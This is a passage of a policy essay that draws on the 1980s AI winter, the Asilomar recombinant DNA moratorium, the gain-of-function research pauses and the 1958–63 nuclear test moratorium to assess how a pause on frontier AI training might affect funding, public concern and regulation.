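In the autumn of 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the DARPA office that ran most of Strategic Computing. DARPA supplied most of the public money for American AI research, so his appointment mattered to the whole field. Schwartz thought that AI was possible in principle but nowhere near ready, because computers were too slow and methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which would be impossible with any number of rowers. He preferred to wait for a promising technology to emerge and then back it, and in the late 1980s he believed that technology was parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once.

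Schwartz toured the laboratories and made researchers justify their grants. At one meeting he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while each project head stood alone at the other and had fifteen minutes or less to defend the project. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him measurements of their progress in speech recognition, navigation and language processing, and he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas".

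His office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a cut of about a third. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, and he ended the self-driving vehicle project. But he increased funding for speech recognition, which was making measurable progress, and started programmes in machine learning and in computer models of neurons. Robert Simpson, who managed some of the AI projects, opposed the cuts with a list of more than eighty AI systems in use or at the prototype stage. Simpson convinced Schwartz's superior, Craig Fields, to restore much of the money for basic AI research in 1991.

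The collapse of the market may have made these cuts easier, but it doesn't fully explain them. Roland and Shiman trace the change of mood to commercial AI, where Lisp machines were failing and start-ups were delivering products more slowly than their investors expected. But Schwartz also had his own reasons, and argued in a 1987 encyclopedia article that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for narrow tasks and that nobody had found general principles behind them. Federal budget cuts also reduced DARPA's funding in those years, including for the parallel computing projects he liked. Investors and officials were reacting to the same weaknesses, and it is hard to say how much they influenced each other.

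Fear of AI had little to do with the collapse. Some critics of Strategic Computing considered it a thinly disguised plan to build "killer robots", but Schwartz cut the military applications because he thought they were not working.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had alarmed other governments, also ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals. Britain's Alvey programme received no funding for a second phase.

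### A bad name

The damage to AI's reputation outlasted the cuts at DARPA. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. It fully recovered only in the early 2010s. In Google's database of digitised books, "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often in 2010 as at its peak. From 1995 to 2010, every Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, went to people in other fields.

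Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide.

Much of the work continued under other names. Programmers who automated decisions with rules now called the method "business logic", and Oracle added rule processing to its databases. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy software that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer. Neural networks, which AI textbooks had ignored, developed under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". In 1996 NCR put a neural network from Bell Labs into its machines for reading cheques. IEEE Spectrum's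 *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the cheap computers that had replaced expert systems gave this research more computing power.

As late as 2011, when the organiser of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, few were interested. Yet their methods became the basis of today's frontier models. The AI winter had cut funding for expert systems, which had disappointed people, while researchers elsewhere kept developing the approach that eventually worked. A funding winter is therefore a poor substitute for a pause.

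### Disappointment and fear

The collapse depended on customers and funders concluding that the technology did not do what its sellers had promised. In *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, Cummins quotes Yann LeCun, who helped create the cheque-reading system, as saying that AI winters in general came "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". The question for a pause is whether people would reach the same conclusion if a government stopped the training of new models because it thought them too powerful.

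There are good reasons to expect the opposite. The government would be declaring that AI works too well, despite considerable political damage to itself. Companies gave up on expert systems after trying to maintain them, whereas a halt in training would leave customers using the same models that had satisfied them the week before. Alarm about AI can also attract money. Congress funded Strategic Computing because it believed that intelligent machines would give Japan a dangerous advantage. A halt in one country might convince other governments that frontier models were worth having and lead them to spend more. But Congress was afraid of losing a race, which is a reason to build faster, while people who fear the technology itself may want nobody to build it.

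A pause could cause a winter because investors need a return, and a powerful product that nobody may develop further can be as bad an investment as a useless one. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp lost favour partly because they were slower than their backers expected, and a pause is a deliberate delay. The makers of Lisp machines are an even more relevant example, because their products worked but cheaper ones caught up. If a pause prevented the leading companies from training better models, competitors below the limit could keep improving until they offered nearly the same thing for less. The leaders would then lose the advantage that justified their spending. Customers would benefit, as they did when they moved from Lisp machines to Sun workstations, so AI companies could fail without people losing interest in AI.

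Nuclear power suggests that a reputation for danger does not protect an industry's funding. Roland and Shiman describe it as a technical success that Americans turned against when they found it more dangerous and more costly than its promoters had said. Senator thinks AI could lose funding in a similar way. Companies racing each other might release a system they did not understand and cause a disaster. Governments would then impose heavy and overly broad regulation, and funding for both research and applications would disappear. Senator treats this separately from disillusionment, which is how the expert systems boom ended. This forecast starts with a disaster, whereas a precautionary pause would come before one, and its supporters hope it would prevent one.

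A halt imposed out of fear would probably leave people's belief in AI intact, or strengthen it, while making it harder to profit from the next model. Investment could still fall severely if the halt had no end date or also restricted existing products. But the halt would be less likely to cause a slump like the one after 1987, when the stigma lasted long after DARPA had restored much of its funding. Investors who left because of a legal limit would have a clear reason to return when it was lifted, whereas those who left because expert systems failed had to wait for a different product.

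The two kinds of slowdown would also affect governments differently. Built In's *What Is AI Winter?* includes the argument that winters help regulators and the public catch up with a fast-moving industry. Officials had plenty of time to do so in the 1990s, but little reason to write rules for a technology that seemed not to work. Officials who stopped AI development out of fear would at least start with a reason to write rules.

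## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Fear, rather than disappointment, led biologists to halt some genetic experiments in 1974 and the US government to stop funding some virology research in 2014. Officials used both pauses to write rules. The rules from the first pause are still in force fifty years later, but the government has replaced those from the second twice in less than ten years.

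### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different sources, often different species. In the usual method, a biologist cuts out a gene with enzymes, splices it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides and may also make the protein the gene encodes. A tank of bacteria carrying the human insulin gene, for example, can produce human insulin. In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University reported the first DNA molecule made from the genomes of different organisms (Lukiw, 2023, *A tribute to Dr. Paul Berg*).

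The alarm began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop the experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg at first saw no real danger and hoped to learn how tumours form, but Mertz gave up the project. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned animal DNA in bacteria with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. Their success made both the hazards and the profits seem much closer.

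Biologists at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids decided to make their concerns public, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

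About 140 people, nearly all scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They discussed how the work should resume, not whether it should, and agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. Laboratories would use physical containment, which the NIH later graded from P1 to P4, and biological containment, meaning strains of bacteria or viruses unlikely to spread to people. The general moratorium had lasted seven months, but the participants still wanted to put off the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the institutions it funded, based largely on what the meeting had agreed.

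### The dispute in Cambridge

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest level of containment, in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. It announced a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and one threatened to move out of the building. Others belonged to or sympathised with Science for the People, a left-wing group that had grown out of the antiwar movement and wanted the public to take part in such decisions. In June 1976 a weekly newspaper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

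Vellucci had feuded with Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problems. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that his lasting contribution was to turn a question about research policy into one about public health, over which cities had broad legal powers. At the hearings, Vellucci asked why the work had to take place in one of the country's most densely populated cities. When a biochemist assured him that it was safe, he recalled finding millions of dead fish in the Charles River as a boy.

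The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory staff. The council enacted these recommendations in an ordinance that also banned work requiring P4 containment and created a city committee to supervise the universities' own safety committees.

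The ordinance inconvenienced researchers. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his university that the city had forbidden research the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT or farther away until their own was ready. The city's health commissioner was unsympathetic and suggested that if researchers lacked suitably safe organisms, they should create some.

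This was a backlash against the technology, and the scientists' pause had helped to cause it. Residents who knew little biology could reason that experts don't stop their own experiments for nothing. Five years after Asilomar, an alderman in neighbouring Somerville asked a group of scientists how they thought his constituents felt, if people with the scientists' training had once been frightened. Opposition to the pause itself came mostly from biologists. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later publicly regretted it and accused the signatories of crying wolf. Opponents of an AI pause expect this complaint from the public, but here it came from a scientist whose own field had suffered the consequences.

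Polls from the following decade suggest that the public remained wary of the research but did not turn against it. In a 1986 survey for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, about two-thirds of American adults expected genetic engineering to make life better, while about half thought its products were at least somewhat likely to pose a serious danger. Without a comparable poll from before 1974, nobody can say how much of that caution came from the moratorium.

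### Why Congress passed no law

The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by threatening to withdraw funding, so private companies could ignore them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, many of which would have covered private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted the federal health department to do it. They also disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules like those in Cambridge.

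Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the strictest proposals, and they had new evidence to show Congress. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign genes. Cohen reported that bacteria could combine DNA from different species under natural conditions, which made the experiments seem less novel. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, and neither chamber voted on any of the other bills.

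The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the start of 1979, under President Carter, after several years in which researchers had found no illness caused by a recombinant organism. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to lower levels of containment. The NIH was responding to experience, and it could do so quickly because it was revising its own grant conditions rather than a law. Scheffler connects the relaxation with the Reagan administration's dislike of regulation, but that administration took office two years after the relaxation began.

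### What happened to the money

The moratorium came too early to cause a financial crash, because almost no biotechnology industry existed in 1974. It also didn't discourage people from starting an industry. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, while the moratorium was still in force, and Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976. In October 1980 the company went public, selling a million shares at $35 each. The price reached $88 within an hour and closed at $71.25, although Genentech had no product of its own on the market. Cetus, another Californian biotechnology company, raised more than $100 million the following year.

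The rules did influence how companies worked and where they settled. Genentech built an insulin gene from chemicals, which let it avoid the strictest limits on cloning human DNA. Its rival Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, took his experiments to Britain's biological warfare laboratory at Porton Down because he feared the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would delay them. Genentech opened its laboratories in industrial South San Francisco. Its general counsel remembered people in Berkeley marching and chanting "we shall not be cloned".

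Gilbert's company, Biogen, nevertheless chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. Its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive said the battle had already been fought in Cambridge, while nobody knew what the surrounding towns would do. By then the ordinance was barely working. The city's committee had lost members, and the council had accidentally repealed the rules in 1978. Biogen helped the city revive them. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees but refused to seek a new permit every year, because the city could then have closed a building on which the company was about to spend millions of dollars.

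The Genetics Institute, another new company, tried to avoid this process and failed. It first chose Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA, but 200 residents came to question its plans, and it gave up when the city seemed ready to ban the technique. It then opened a laboratory in Boston, where hundreds more residents objected, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge. Before the vote on its site there, Vellucci told the company's chief executive privately, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company in the city. He hoped it would bring jobs and tax revenue.

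By 2024 communities around Boston had passed ninety local rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler concludes that the rules helped the industry by protecting investors from sudden changes in public opinion. The companies' letters support this, but the companies also had good reasons to stay near Harvard and MIT whatever the rules. In the early 1980s the industry was growing faster in California, which the *New York Times* attributed to the state's looser regulation. The evidence more firmly supports the conclusion that strict rules did not keep investors away once they knew what the rules were. An AI pause with no published condition for ending it would put investors in the position they faced in Somerville rather than in Cambridge.

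### Buying time or keeping legislators out

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility. In their view, biologists noticed a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, gave up experiments they badly wanted to do, and used the time to design precautions. They lifted the moratorium for most work as soon as they had an alternative, and loosened the rules as the evidence improved.

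Critics think the biologists raised an alarm and then used self-regulation to keep everyone else out. Participants at Asilomar concentrated on whether organisms could escape and make people ill, and largely set aside who would control the technology and for what purpose. Science for the People had no representative there, and the NIH committee that wrote the guidelines consisted mainly of biomedical researchers. One participant later complained that the meeting had done almost nothing about the effect of big business on universities and society. Yi adds that Stanford defended its patent partly as a way to enforce safety, but researchers at Boyer's university broke the guidelines during the race to clone insulin.

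The favourable account fits the events of 1974 and 1975 better. Congress had paid little attention to recombinant DNA until the biologists published their letter, so anyone who mainly wanted to avoid legislators would have kept quiet. The critics have a stronger case about 1977. By then biologists could point to the NIH guidelines when telling Congress that no law was necessary, even though companies didn't have to follow those guidelines.

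Cambridge's experience also weakens the biologists' argument for keeping control. Many of them expected a board of ordinary citizens to ban the research, but the board studied the subject for months and reached conclusions close to the NIH's. Its members also noted that, unlike scientists, they had not worried about whether the universities would lose grants or staff.

### The gain-of-function pause of 2014 to 2017

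Researchers do gain-of-function experiments, which make pathogens more dangerous, partly to learn which natural mutations health officials should watch for. In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. Flu researchers voluntarily halted this work in January 2012, at first for sixty days, and resumed it a year later. The following month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government issued new policies on dangerous pathogens.

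The second halt was compulsory for anyone seeking new federal money. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Like the earlier limits on stem cell funding, the pause did not cover privately funded research. It initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten continue, five on influenza and five on MERS.

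Over the next three years the government commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits, and its biosecurity advisers held public meetings and recommended a new review system. The health department adopted one in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause. Under this system, called P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight), NIH staff looked for proposals likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They sent these to a committee of officials from across the health department, which judged whether the benefits justified the risks and whether the scientists had a safer way to answer the same question.

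By 2022 the committee had examined only three projects. Perhaps few scientists wanted to do such work, or scientists redesigned their experiments to avoid a review. The committee also saw only the projects that the NIH chose to send. The NIH had not sent it a grant for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, because staff decided that the grant fell outside the definition. The committee met in private, so outsiders could not judge whether the low number was reassuring.

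### The subject returns after Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic made gain-of-function research a national political issue. Some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others thought the evidence pointed to an animal origin. In 2022 the government's biosecurity advisers proposed reviewing work on a wider range of pathogens. As Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained in the *New York Times*, the old system focused on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect, but Covid-19 had caused a global disaster with a low fatality rate.

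The White House issued a new policy on risky pathogen research in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it would require more reviews, though fewer than a draft from the previous year. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the new policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not publish detailed information about risky projects.

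That policy was never properly tested. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the office took more than fourteen months.

In the meantime the NIH had to decide which projects were dangerous. Its definition covered research that made a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible, whether or not the agent could cause a pandemic, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that an NIH official had flagged 172 further awards of all kinds for possible suspension. By comparison, the 2014 pause had stopped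 21 projects on three types of virus.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous" research. The earlier systems could approve risky experiments after review. An experiment counts as dangerous if it has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it to resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. A single independent body will review borderline proposals to make sure they stay outside the ban. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

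Even people who wanted stricter oversight disliked the wording. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, told *Science* that officials might apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", in a report carried by SEJ as *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Adding to the uncertainty, under a footnote officials are to weigh the possible benefit to vaccines and treatments against the harm, although the policy otherwise treats dangerous research as unacceptable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should spend money on safer laboratories and training instead.

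The suspension continued after the policy was published. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, told scientists that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements, which it expected to do within 120 days of the policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported in September that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still waiting. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

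The day after the NIH published its notice, Anthony Fauci, who had led the NIH's infectious disease institute during the pandemic, appeared before a Republican-led Senate committee and repeatedly invoked his constitutional right not to answer, the Associated Press reported in *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). Political anger was directed at the officials who had funded risky research, not at the scientists who had asked for a pause in 2014. But Lipsitch and his allies had little control over the result. Once their cause was popular, politicians with other grievances about the pandemic wrote a broader ban than the scientists had asked for. Anton Leicht expects something similar if safety advocates help start a popular movement against AI.

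### Why only one set of rules lasted

The first pause produced lasting rules. The NIH has revised its recombinant DNA guidelines many times since 1976 but has never abandoned them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, and reduces paperwork for low-risk research. Universities would keep the local biosafety committees they set up under the guidelines, so the new policy would extend the system that grew out of Asilomar.

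The gain-of-function pause also produced rules, but they did not last as long. The 2017 system operated for about seven years and examined very few projects. The executive order superseded the next system before it could take effect, and the present ban depends on guidance from each agency. The administration admits that it would need a new law to stop privately funded work. A later president could replace the current policy as easily as this president replaced the last one.

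Part of the difference comes from the hazards. Biologists could do thousands of recombinant DNA experiments, see that nobody became ill and relax the rules without much controversy. A safe record proves much less when people fear a single accident that starts a pandemic. Ten years without an accident would not have reassured critics of gain-of-function research, and Covid-19 persuaded many people that such an accident had already happened. Frontier AI resembles gain-of-function research in this respect if its main danger is a rare catastrophe that earlier models give little warning of.

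The two systems also had different supporters. Thousands of scientists used the recombinant DNA guidelines in their ordinary work, every university that took NIH money needed a committee to apply them, and companies such as Biogen wanted stable rules before they built anything. The 2017 review mattered to only a few virologists, most of whom would have preferred not to have it. When politicians attacked it, no industry or large group of researchers had a reason to defend it.

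Neither pause became permanent, which is evidence against the worry about lock-in, though the 2025 suspension of tuberculosis researchers may be an exception. The worry about disengagement is harder to dismiss. Officials stayed engaged during the gain-of-function pause because they had to design a system that would allow them to lift it. Their attention faded after 2017, when having a review committee made the problem look solved, and they did not ask how many projects the committee had seen until a pandemic prompted them to.

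## The nuclear test moratorium and the treaty of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, started again in 1961, and agreed in 1963 to test only underground. Nuclear weapons had frightened Americans for a decade before the agreement. Within a few years of it, most Americans had stopped talking about them, although the arms race continued. This looks like the disengagement that some opponents of an AI pause predict.

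### Fallout

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere throws up radioactive dust, which the wind can carry a long way before it falls. In early 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 85 miles away. The crew fell ill, and the radiation contributed to one crewman's death.

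Americans soon began to see fallout as a danger at home. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in American wheat and milk in 1959. Scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised doubts. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that a government study in 2001 tentatively linked the fallout to more than 11,000 American deaths.

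The main American campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), began in 1957. One of its advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known pediatrician, frowning at a small girl. Parents could oppose the tests because of radioactive fallout in milk, without having any opinion on nuclear strategy.

### The moratorium and its collapse

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) recounts President Eisenhower's complaint that testing was "not evil" but people had come to believe it was. That summer, experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect nearly all atmospheric tests and most underground ones. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year while the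 three governments negotiated a permanent ban.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to finish their planned tests before the talks opened on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days afterwards, which Eisenhower (1958) complained about in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. None of the three then tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

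The moratorium consisted of separate promises, with no treaty or inspectors. When the American promise expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the country was free to resume testing, but he promised to give notice first. He added that weapons research would continue in the laboratories. The moratorium therefore paused testing but not the rest of the weapons programme.

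Underground tests were the main obstacle to a permanent ban, because a small one could look like an earthquake on instruments. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites, at first 20 times a year and later perhaps five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not accept more than three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The negotiators came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations worsened.

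McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, blames the failure on doubts that cheating could be detected, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over world opinion. In Washington the pressure came mainly from the military. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department thought the moratorium was delaying new weapons and endangering the country. Soviet commanders also pressed Khrushchev to resume testing, and he did so on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

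There was little sign of a public backlash against the moratorium. In late 1959, after a year without tests, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue. Boyer notes that opposition to testing weakened whenever relations with the Soviet Union worsened, so the Berlin crisis may have made it easier for Kennedy to resume testing.

### What the treaty stopped

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides more eager for a treaty. They still could not agree on inspections, so they chose a narrower ban that the Americans had first suggested in 1959. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs supported it only after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring of other countries.

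The following figures come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France and China | All tests | Of these, in the atmosphere or under water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 55 | 50 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 116 | 101 |
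| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 71 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 178 | 117 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 4 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 60 | 1 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 58 | 1 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 76 | 9 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 | 0 | 5 | 64 | 5 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 | 0 | 6 | 79 | 6 |

The moratorium mostly changed when the tests took place. Governments rushed to test before it began and rushed even more after it ended, and from 1958 to 1962 the world averaged about 74 tests a year, more than in 1957. Critics of an AI pause who warn about compute overhang predict a similar jump once a pause ends, though the nuclear governments had stored up weapon designs, not computing power.

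The treaty had a much clearer effect on fallout. The three countries that negotiated it never again tested in the atmosphere. France and China, which did not sign, carried out another 69 atmospheric tests. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* reports that China conducted the last of these in 1980 and that underground explosions also leaked some radiation.

The treaty did not slow the development of weapons. The United States conducted 229 tests from 1964 to 1968, compared with 151 in the five years before the moratorium. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons because it made underground testing routine.

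Matthew Barnett cited above-ground nuclear testing as an example of a temporary moratorium that became permanent. But the moratorium collapsed, and the governments then negotiated a different ban, which lasted partly because it left them a way to continue testing.

### Public concern after 1963

The Senate approved the treaty by a large majority in September 1963, and the press greeted it with what one conservative columnist called "euphoria". In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems. Boyer gives no yearly count of press coverage but reports that magazine articles on nuclear weapons, which had jumped in number in 1954, declined steeply after 1963. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but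 only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

Fear of war had started to fall before the treaty. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports Gallup polls that asked Americans whether a world war was likely within five years. In September 1961, 53 per cent said yes. By April 1963, after the missile crisis had ended peacefully and four months before the treaty, 24 per cent did. The figure rose to 34 per cent by June 1965, but the campaign against nuclear weapons did not recover.

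In other countries the protests kept growing for a while after the treaty. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013), a chapter by the historian who also wrote the account of Eisenhower's complaint, counts 200,000 people on antinuclear marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962 and half a million in 20 countries in 1964. This growth suggests that the treaty alone was not enough to satisfy the public. The movement later collapsed in those countries too.

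### Boyer's explanations

Boyer first considers two common explanations for the silence. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people numbed themselves to a threat too terrible to contemplate, while other writers blamed the influence of the armed forces and their suppliers. Boyer accepts that both played a part, but neither explains why Americans were so active in 1960 and so quiet in 1970. He offers five reasons of his own:

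- **The risk seemed smaller.** The treaty and those that followed looked like progress, and relations with the Soviet Union really had improved.
- **The weapons were out of sight.** Tests no longer produced mushroom clouds or news about contaminated milk. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed in 1967 that people could not see, feel, taste or smell the missiles, "and so we scarcely think of them".
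- **Officials promoted peaceful uses of the atom.** Promises of cheap nuclear electricity and medical advances competed with images of destruction.
- **Strategy became a subject for specialists.** Their theory of deterrence, which held that the weapons existed to prevent their own use, was also reassuring.
- **Protesters turned to Vietnam and to the New Left,** the radical student movement of the 1960s, which thought groups like SANE timid and undemocratic.

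The Vietnam War is the most serious alternative to the treaty as an explanation for the decline in antinuclear activism. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was the ninth item on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. In a 1969 poll, 63 per cent of Americans named Vietnam among the country's most important problems and 2 per cent named nuclear war. Wittner counts Vietnam among the causes, along with the treaty, better relations with the Soviet Union and the exhaustion of activists after a decade of campaigning.

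But the decline began too early for Vietnam to have caused all of it. The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noticed the change of mood in January 1964, and the Student Peace Union collapsed that spring, but the major escalation of the war came in February 1965. In Smith's figures, foreign affairs made up 72 per cent of the problems Americans named in November 1962 but only 20 per cent in June 1964, and rose above 50 per cent again in 1965. Americans had therefore turned away from foreign dangers before the escalation. However, the polls have a gap between December 1962 and March 1964, so they cannot show whether the fall began before or after the treaty.

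Some of the best evidence against the treaty comes from student activists. Soon after the governments announced it, Students for a Democratic Society, the main New Left organisation, published a manifesto citing it as a sign that Washington wanted to avoid nuclear war. The organisation concluded that it could concentrate on poverty at home and American interventions abroad. Its members were politically committed and had grown up afraid of the bomb, but the treaty helped persuade them that competent people were dealing with the danger.

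The treaty probably did a lot to start the decline in the United States, after the end of the missile crisis had already calmed people down. The Vietnam War better explains why the decline lasted.

### Why the moratorium did not have the same effect

The public did not lose interest when testing stopped completely during the moratorium. The poll in which 64 per cent of Americans named war as the most urgent problem dates from 1959, when none of the three countries was testing, and SANE filled Madison Square Garden in New York in May 1960, before testing resumed. Fallout from earlier tests was still turning up in food, the negotiations were in the news, and any of the three governments could start testing again. The treaty removed most of these reminders. It ended the fallout that had been reaching people's food, seemed permanent, and moved the remaining tests underground, where the public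 did not see them.

A pause in training frontier models would be more like the moratorium in this respect. Existing AI products would remain in use, so people who disliked what those products did to their jobs or their children would still have reason to complain. Officials would see fewer startling new models, which might reduce their interest, but they would also have to decide when to end a temporary pause. The closest equivalent of the 1963 treaty would be a law that removed the most upsetting products from the market while companies continued to train more capable models for their own use. The prediction of disengagement is more convincing for such a law than for a pause.

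### What governments agreed next

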